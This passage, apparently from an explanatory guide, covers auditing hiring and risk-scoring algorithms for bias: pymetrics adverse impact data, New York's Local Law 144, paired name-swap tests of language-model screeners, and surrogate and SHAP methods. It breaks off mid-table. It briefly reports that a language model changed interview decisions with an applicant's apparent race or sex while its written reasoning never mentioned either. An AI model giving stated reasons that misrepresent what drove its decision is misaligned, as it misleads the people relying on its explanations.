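Across all positions combined, Black applicants' selection rate was 90 per cent of White applicants', above the four-fifths threshold, and no other racial group fell below it. When positions were tested separately, 10.62 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 per cent of all applications Black applicants made, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74 per cent of Asian applications. If Black and Asian applicants to all these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have been recommended.

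The flagged positions account for a much larger share of applications than of positions, partly because a z-test detects a gap more easily when many people apply. A position with few applicants and an equally bad ratio may not be flagged.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 positions that treat two groups identically, about 50 will reach a z of 1.96 by luck. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k for which

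p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / (number of tests),

and accepts the results up to that rank. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted results should then be flukes. The correction removed most of the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants but left well over half of the positions flagged for Black applicants. The team adds that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

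Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. A group's ratio for the whole occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

This evidence all comes from one vendor, whose games may behave quite differently from software that reads résumés. The researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models picked people who suited the job, and their data did not show whom the employers finally hired. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, which matters in American law. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

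### Two earlier checks on the same vendor

Pymetrics had already passed two examinations. Its own researchers had compared selection rates among real applicants and found no difference that would prompt legal scrutiny. But Bommasani and colleagues object that these researchers reported only aggregate results. The new study also found no ratio of selection rates below four-fifths when it aggregated the data.

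The other examination was an external audit that computer scientists at Northeastern University carried out in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. Pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university, before Pymetrics knew the results, and four Pymetrics employees are among the paper's authors. The paper states that these employees did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

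This audit checked whether Pymetrics's software applied the four-fifths rule before the company released a model. Pymetrics tested each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with demographic groups in equal proportion. The company said it released a model only if every impact ratio reached 0.8, both when the top half of scores passed and when the top 30 per cent did.

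The auditors read the code from seven completed projects and confirmed that the models did not receive race or sex as inputs. They then tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on the client's employees. Each time, either the test caught the model or the software removed the bias. But they found that nothing in the software stopped staff from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent that, which the auditors thought reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

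They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use. Their result is therefore compatible with the later one, since a model can treat groups alike in a large, balanced pool of past players and still treat them differently among applicants for one job, who may differ from that pool in age, education or experience.

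Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They could not directly check whether the bias group resembled real applicants, but they were partly reassured by the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed. The figures for 2018 to 2022 suggest that the retests missed some failing models or caught them only after many people had applied.

### New York City's Local Law 144

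In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Employers must also notify job candidates that they use such a tool.

The rules of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, require auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. This ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. Auditors must also calculate it for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. They may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so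 it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a ratio of 0.3.

For software that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The ratio between these shares can differ greatly from the ratio between the groups' selection rates when an employer uses the software. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at the interview stage is 0.33.

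Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its worked example seems to merge all the data, which erases the differences between positions and even between employers. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer can rely on an audit containing little or no data from its own hiring. They collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports by early November 2024, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

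The rules allow "test data" when real data are too scarce, and 16 per cent of the reports used some. Two of these reports provide no evidence of how the software treats real people. In one, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in the other, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

**Employers who decide the law doesn't apply.** For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent other parts of the job market.

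The researchers could not show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies may therefore use the same model and only one of them need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or falls outside it.

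Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio does not violate Local Law 144, but it could help someone sue under federal law. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In the later, larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. The second figure is higher partly because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Neither sample includes audits that employers did not publish.

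In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

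The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble getting complaints to it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer who was supposedly breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law.

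The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to review published audits more closely and handle complaints better. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

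### What the rates cannot show

An auditor can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them, and many applicants prefer not to say. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group might really have. If the system selected a_sel of a_app known members of the group, and x applicants did not state their group, then

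a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the system rejected every one. The upper limit applies if they all belong to this group and the system selected every one. For example, a system might select 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and some of another 50 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.9. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be from 0.6 to 1.27.

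By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in New York could really be below 0.8. The calculation is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a test that depends on a single threshold.

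The pymetrics data have the same gap on a larger scale, with race missing for 59.83 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who withheld their race and had to leave out positions with too few answers. This seems right for the number of people affected, but it assumes that applicants who withheld their race fared much like those who gave it. If they did not, the ratio at any particular position could be wrong in either direction.

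Auditors also find disparities only between the groups they compare. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could comply fully even if the software rejected every applicant over fifty or with a career break. Grouping applicants by both race and sex can also change the result. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84 per cent of Black women's applications to pymetrics positions, a much larger share than for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, since the more groups an auditor compares, the higher the best group's selection rate tends to be by chance. As auditors combine more characteristics, some groups soon become too small to compare reliably.

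Some of the people a system treats badly may have no recorded group in common. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, only about 3 per cent would have failed at all four. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted too few failures. For comparison, they examined an experiment in which economists had sent some 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies, and found that repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict.

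One reason for the difference is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other positions, so models that weigh the games similarly will reject the same people. Some employers shared a model. When the team had 495 models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, each applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Still, many models may give lower scores for the same way of playing, and this could be a criterion that nobody chose. A comparison by race or sex would miss it if the people who play that way are spread evenly across those groups.

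When an auditor finds a disparity, the ratio does not show its cause. The pymetrics models received neither race nor any obvious stand-in for it, such as a postcode. The gaps might come from which employees were used as training examples, from a game that some groups play differently for reasons unrelated to the job, or from differences between the people who happened to apply. At position 1 in the example, the software might be penalising a word that appears more often on group Y's résumés, or fewer people in group Y might hold a licence that the job requires. The employer should remove the first criterion and may have to keep the second, but both would produce the same 40 selections out of 100, ratio of 0.67 and z of 3.7.

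## Changing one thing in an application and watching the decision

An auditor who can submit applications to the software can use a paired test to check whether it penalises a word on group Y's résumés. The auditor submits two versions of an application that differ only in that word. Both describe the same person with the same licence, so the licence can't explain a difference in the decisions. Social scientists used paired tests on human employers long before anyone used them on models.

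### Fictitious applicants

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with typically White names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. Bommasani and colleagues used this larger experiment as a comparison for pymetrics.

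The team chose 108 large companies and looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. Each vacancy was to receive eight applications, in four pairs. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90 per cent of the people who have it are of one race. The researchers usually left a day or two between pairs to avoid making employers suspicious. They recorded whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

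The two applications in a pair differed in more than the name, because a recruiter would have noticed identical ones. The researchers assigned schools, past jobs, ages and other details at random, regardless of name. Over 83,643 applications, these details balance out almost exactly, so the average difference in contact rates can be attributed to the names. Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

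Companies varied widely around this average. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against applicants with Black names, using a method that should wrongly flag about one of them. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the two groups did equally well on average.

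An experiment like this tests software and recruiters together, from the application to the first phone call. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so they doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies. They also warn that the method can miss discrimination at later stages, or against applicants with other levels of qualification.

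### Testing a model instead of an employer

A model that keeps no memory between submissions scores each copy of an application without being influenced by earlier copies, which a recruiter can't do. An auditor can therefore submit copies that differ by one word, and can do this for thousands of applications at little cost. The result is also more specific than that of the field experiment, which gives an average over many applicants. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a paired test shows whether the name changed the decision on a particular application.

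Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the field experiment to fourteen large language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings, changing only the name within each pair, and asked each model whether to call the candidate back. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap among human employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

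A company could therefore reverse the direction of its bias by changing the model behind its screening software. However, the prompts gave the employer, job title, location and date of each posting without describing the work.

### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a screening model selects on career breaks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the property to test, here a career break of one year.
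2. Write two versions of each application, with and without the break, and change nothing else.
3. Submit each version separately, with the same job description, instructions and settings.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision flips, keeping the two directions apart.
5. Test whether chance could explain the imbalance between the two directions.

The third step matters because language models are sensitive to the order in which résumés appear. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four models pairs of résumés, and all four chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each résumé separately and comparing the scores.

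With 2,000 pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Selected with the break | Rejected with the break |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected without the break** | 700 | 120 |
| **Rejected without the break** | 80 | 1,100 |

The model selects 820 applications without the break (41 per cent) and 780 with it (39 per cent). The break lowers the selection rate by 2 percentage points, which also equals (120 − 80) / 2,000.

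McNemar's test asks whether an imbalance like this could be luck. It ignores the 1,800 pairs that got the same decision twice, because they don't favour either version. If the break made no difference, each of the 200 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8.

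Luck alone would produce a value of 8 or more about once in 200 tries (p ≈ 0.005). Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which is slightly more cautious and gives 7.6 here (p ≈ 0.006).

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive because most of the variation between applicants comes from their qualifications, and comparing each application with its altered copy removes that variation. If the 820 and 780 selections had come from two separate groups of 2,000 people, the z-test for comparing selection rates would give only 1.29, well short of significance.

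However, McNemar's test detects only a net preference. If 100 decisions had flipped each way, χ² would be zero, even though the break had apparently changed one decision in ten. The hiring model that favours career breaks for research jobs and penalises them for sales jobs would produce this pattern. An auditor should therefore report the share of pairs that flipped as well as the net effect, and analyse different kinds of job separately. In the study by Gao and colleagues, one of Meta's smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but its decisions differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 1,460 of those flips must have favoured the White name.

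### When identical applications get different scores

Some of those flips may have nothing to do with names, because a system can give the same application two different scores. In *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, two staff members applied for invented jobs on the recruitment platforms Talenteria and Manatal. The group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to all ten listings for each role.

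Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a score of 28 per cent. Talenteria's scores for scripted answers in its automated video interviews also varied, from 4.9 to 6.0 for the legal officer.

On Talenteria, an employer can have the software reject everyone below a chosen score. A threshold of 6 would have rejected two of the ten identical legal officers. When the researchers set that threshold in a second round, the software rejected two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. So the software was inconsistent both in scoring applicants and in applying the threshold.

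Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that such scores can vary, and said it had since moved to newer OpenAI models and changed its scoring. Manatal did not reply. The tests used free trial accounts and only two people's CVs, so they can't show how often real applicants are affected. But variation like this could make a careless paired test misleading. An auditor who had put a man's name on the copy that scored 7.23 and a woman's on the copy that scored 5.5 would have mistaken the difference for a large effect of sex.

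Random variation doesn't favour either version, so over many pairs it shouldn't create a net effect, but it makes the number of flips hard to interpret. In the career break example, the break might have caused all 120 and 80 flips. Or it might have changed only 40 decisions, all in the same direction, with random variation adding 80 flips each way. The net effect is 2 points in both cases, but in the second the break never helps an applicant.

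The remedy is to also submit identical copies and count how often the decision flips between them. Auditors of language models often set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Gao and colleagues did this and treated the decisions as fixed. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, so repeat runs are still needed.

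### What else the edit changes

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) also compares each CV with a version that ChatGPT wrote from the applicant's name, past jobs and the full job advertisement. The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms, even though they still contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Talenteria gave the technologist's ChatGPT version 4.57 almost every time and never less than 4.4, whereas the technologist's own CV never got above 3.3. Manatal gave the same ChatGPT version 55 per cent on one submission and 78 on another, both far above the original's usual 28. Random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

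It is less clear what the platforms were responding to. The ChatGPT versions differed from the originals in authorship, style, the details they left out and how closely they followed the advertisement. Talenteria says its system does not specifically favour AI-written CVs, and that a CV tailored to a job description may score well because it contains more matching terms. Privacy International also suggests keyword matching as a possible cause. If that is right, people who copied phrases from the advertisement by hand would gain just as much. Testing a third version, written by a person but using the advertisement's terms, would help settle the question.

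An edit that changes several things at once is confounded, and even changing only a name can do this. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that names carry information about age and popularity, and they often indicate social class too. An employer that prefers Emily to Lakisha might be reacting to the class it associates with each name.

Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing names within each race and sex. If employers cared about the family background that a name suggests, some Black women's names should have done better than others. They found no significant differences and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and sex. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect a class signal that all the Black names share and all the White names lack.

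Language models may pick up such a signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what a set of names suggested. All four identified the intended race every time. One also read 93 per cent of the Black names as lower in status, another read none that way, and no model read any White name that way. Models can also have preferences about class. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found a large effect in favour of working-class candidates. Some of the recent preference for Black names could therefore be a preference about class, though nobody has shown this for the models Gao and colleagues tested.

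One way to deal with a confounded edit is to take it apart. Keita and colleagues wrote men's and women's versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each. The versions differed in the name line (name, title and pronouns) and in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models gave the men's versions higher average salaries, by 1 to 3 per cent. For 300 of the résumés, the team then also tried the two mixed combinations. With invented figures, the four estimates for one résumé might be:

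| | Wording typical for women | Wording typical for men |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's name line** | $80,000 | $81,000 |
| **Man's name line** | $80,600 | $81,800 |

Changing the name line adds $600 with one wording and $800 with the other, an average of $700. Changing the wording adds an average of $1,100. Together these make up the full $1,800 difference between the two original versions. In the real data, where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording for the rest. Someone who tested only the two original versions could have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

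Even the name line contains several signals, since "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married. Keita and colleagues found that this affected the salary estimate in only one model, GPT-3.5. They also used hundreds of names for each group so that no single unusual name could determine the result.

Using several kinds of signal for the same group is a further safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. An auditor who has tested only names should therefore report an effect of names and be careful about calling it an effect of race.

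### How realistic detail changes the result

A paired test can also mislead when the whole situation is artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

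In a simple version of the task, four models with openly available weights had racial gaps of at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gaps widened for all four models, and Mistral Small 24B's grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the added detail. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

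Wherever these biases appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps in the commercial models were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description, though those passages had seemed a likely cause.

Part of the explanation may be how close the candidates were to the threshold. Suppose a name adds two points to a candidate's score. It can change the decision only for candidates who would otherwise fall less than two points short. There may be few such candidates when a model accepts nearly everyone and many more when it becomes stricter, even though the name is still worth two points. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the simple task and 40 per cent in the realistic one. Karvonen and Marks recorded yes-or-no decisions, which can't show whether the model's preference grew or more candidates were close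 enough to the threshold to be affected. An auditor who can see the scores should compare those too. The distinction makes no difference to the people who lose an interview, and either way the auditor needs to test with the threshold, instructions and job details that the employer uses.

A model that rejects everyone shows no gap in acceptance rates. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost every candidate under the 10 per cent rule, so they relaxed the rule until the model accepted 39 per cent. It then favoured Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 points. Auditors can guard against an uninformative result by including some pairs that differ in a relevant qualification. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used such pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96 per cent of them.

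The relaxed test also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on the model's stated reasons. For 63 résumés, Claude's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it recommended an interview for Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé, describing the government experience as transferable for Williams but counting it against Baker.

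These experiments covered one occupation and left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in a working system could be larger or smaller. They still show that finding no gap on a simplified task is poor evidence that there is none on the real task.

### Proxies that the edit leaves in place

If a résumé mentions a women's chess club, changing the applicant's name from Emily to Ryan leaves a strong hint of the applicant's sex. A model that relies on the club and ignores the name will give both versions the same score, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't select on sex. Even careful editing may not be enough. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose can reveal identity after the obvious identifiers are removed.

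Karvonen and Marks tested one such proxy. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, choosing either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse. The colleges were similar in region and standing, but they could still differ in prestige or academic focus. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible comes from altering the models' internal activity, which requires white-box access.

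*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) also compared edits to the text with changes inside the model, in simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The internal changes often revealed substantial dependence on protected attributes where the edits suggested little or none.

The auditor can change the proxies along with the name, but each extra change makes it harder to tell which one mattered. A sensible compromise is to test the name both alone and with its proxies. If changing the name alone has no effect, but changing the name, the club and the college together does, the auditor can restore them one at a time to see which changes mattered. This works only for proxies that somebody has thought of.

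Some systems don't offer anything obvious to edit. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied receive only records of how people play games. An auditor could alter those records, for instance by making a player appear slower or more willing to take risks, and see whether the recommendation changes. The auditor would first have to decide which of the many recorded features to alter, and by how much.

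## Describing the whole model from its answers

A paired test checks only for a criterion the auditor already suspects. Testing whether a model penalises career breaks, for example, won't reveal that the model also rewards people who live near the office. Other methods don't require a prior suspicion. The auditor collects the model's outputs for many cases, builds a description of how each input affects them, and checks the description for anything odd.

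### Average response curves

The simplest description is a partial dependence plot, a curve showing how the model's average output changes with one input. To draw the curve for age, an auditor takes a set of real applications, changes every applicant's age to 20, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. The auditor then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. At an age of v, the height of the curve is

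PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, zᵢ),

where f is the model's score, n is the number of applications, and zᵢ stands for all the other inputs of application i.

The average can hide opposite effects, so the hiring model that favours career breaks for research jobs and penalises them for sales jobs would produce a flat line for career breaks. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* suggests plotting a separate line for each case to reveal such effects. Half of the lines would then rise and half would fall, but the auditor would still have to work out that the difference depends on the type of job.

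As in a paired test, changing one input and leaving the rest alone can create unrealistic people. In Molnar's example, a curve for height includes people two metres tall who weigh less than 50 kilograms, and their scores count equally towards the average.

A plot can cover only the inputs that the model receives. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated a labour market of 2,000 job seekers in which experience depended on age and gender. One of their models received only experience. It could disadvantage one gender through experience, but gender's effect could not be plotted because gender was not an input. In the simulated data, the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other, so they argue for examining such attributes together.

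Hansen and Loftus also question whether auditors should rely on black-box explanations at all. Their objection is strong when the auditor wants to know whether a hiring process is fair, because fairness depends on how people got their experience and who applied. It is weaker when the auditor only wants to know how the model uses its inputs.

### A readable copy of the model

An auditor can also fit a surrogate model, a simpler and readable model that reproduces the audited model's outputs. It might be a short decision tree or a weighted sum. The auditor trains it like any other model, except that the label is the audited model's score instead of a real outcome. A common measure of how good the copy is, called R², compares two sums over a set of test cases:

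R² = 1 − Σ(model's score − surrogate's score)² / Σ(model's score − average score)².

A perfect copy has an R² of 1. A surrogate that gives everyone the average score has an R² of 0.

A very high R² doesn't show that the surrogate contains every selection criterion. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the model subtracts one point from the scores of the 1 per cent of applicants who share a rare property. A surrogate that missed this penalty but copied everything else perfectly would still have an R² of about 0.99. The penalty could easily decide whether those applicants are interviewed or rejected.

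### Comparing the scores with what happened

A surrogate can show that a lender's model gives young borrowers higher risk scores, but young borrowers may in fact default more often. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) address this by fitting two readable models to the same records and comparing them. The mimic model predicts the audited system's scores, and the outcome model predicts actual outcomes, such as whether the borrower defaulted. The auditor needs only records of the inputs, scores and outcomes, without having to query the system.

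Both models have the same additive form:

output = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each hᵢ is a curve for one input, and each hᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs. Because the contributions are added together, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's. Where the difference is positive, the system assigns more risk to people of that age than the outcomes support. The team calculates a confidence interval for each difference to avoid mistaking noise for a real difference.

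Some scores have an uneven relationship to actual risk, so the team transforms them to follow the observed risk before making the comparison. For example, among people with a Chicago Police risk score below 350, actual risk hardly changed with the score, but above 350 it climbed steeply.

They first checked the method on two systems whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 inputs, the mimic recovered these weights and gave every other input zero. The other was the Chicago Police score, which predicts involvement in a shooting. The department had released 16 inputs and said the score used eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none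 to the rest, which included race and sex.

The team then audited COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. The mimic and the outcome model showed very similar effects for previous offences but differed for defendants aged 18 and 19. The mimic gave this group a low risk, although their actual risk appeared to be the highest of any age. Compared with the outcomes, the mimic also overestimated the risk for African Americans and women, and underestimated it for White defendants and men.

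These gaps are harder to interpret. Only 3 per cent of the defendants were between 18 and 20, and Tan and colleagues warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination. The mimic was also a poor copy, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A more complex random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the mimic's training data only reduced its error from 2.0 to 1.98.

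Tan and colleagues devised a test for one likely cause. If the system uses an input that the records lack, and that input helps to predict the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other systems. COMPAS therefore probably uses something missing from ProPublica's records. This makes the result on race harder to interpret. If the missing input differs between Black and White defendants, its effect would show up in the mimic as an effect of race.

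The method's main advantage, according to the team, is that the auditor doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. In an audit of the lending company Lending Club, for example, the outcome model showed that a mortgage raised a borrower's risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than in later years. This effect was much smaller in the mimic, which could mean that the company had been slow to update its model. An auditor with a list of protected groups would have had no reason to check the combination of mortgage and year. But both inputs were already columns in the records.

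### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution describes one decision at a time by dividing the model's output for that case among the inputs. The most widely used method, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

Suppose a lender's model receives only two facts about each applicant and gives these scores:

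| | No steady job | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| **Low savings** | 10 | 30 |
| **High savings** | 50 | 90 |

A quarter of applicants fall into each cell, so the average score is 45. An applicant with high savings and a steady job scores 90. SHAP divides the 45 points above the average between the two inputs.

SHAP calculates each input's contribution by fixing some inputs at this applicant's values and filling in the others from randomly chosen applicants. The average score is 70 with only savings fixed at "high" and 60 with only the job fixed at "steady". The contribution of savings depends on the order in which the inputs are fixed. Fixing savings first raises the average from 45 to 70, a gain of 25. Fixing savings after the job raises it from 60 to 90, a gain of 30. The SHAP value of savings is the average of the two gains, 27.5. For the job, the gains are 15 and 20, so its SHAP value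 is 17.5. The two SHAP values add up to 45, the full rise from 45 to 90.

With d inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average score with the inputs in S fixed. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. A model with 30 inputs has over a billion possible sets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

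### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, an auditor can't safely infer from a feature's contribution how the score would change if that feature changed. For example, if savings contributed 27.5 points to an applicant's score, the score would not necessarily fall if the applicant had less saved.

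The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score, as 27.5 and 17.5 do. When a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, are both complete and linear.

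The theorem also assumes that the audited model comes from a rich class, meaning one that includes models that behave in any chosen way near the case in question and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify. Finally, the theorem assumes that some of the cases in the average lie outside the range the auditor is asking about.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an applicant has five years' experience, and the auditor wants to know whether slightly more would raise or lower the score under each of three models that use only experience. For each model, linearity gives all the other inputs an attribution of zero, so by completeness the attribution of experience must equal the applicant's score minus the average score.

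| Model | Score at 4 years | At 5 years | At 6 years | Average over everyone | SHAP value at 5 years |
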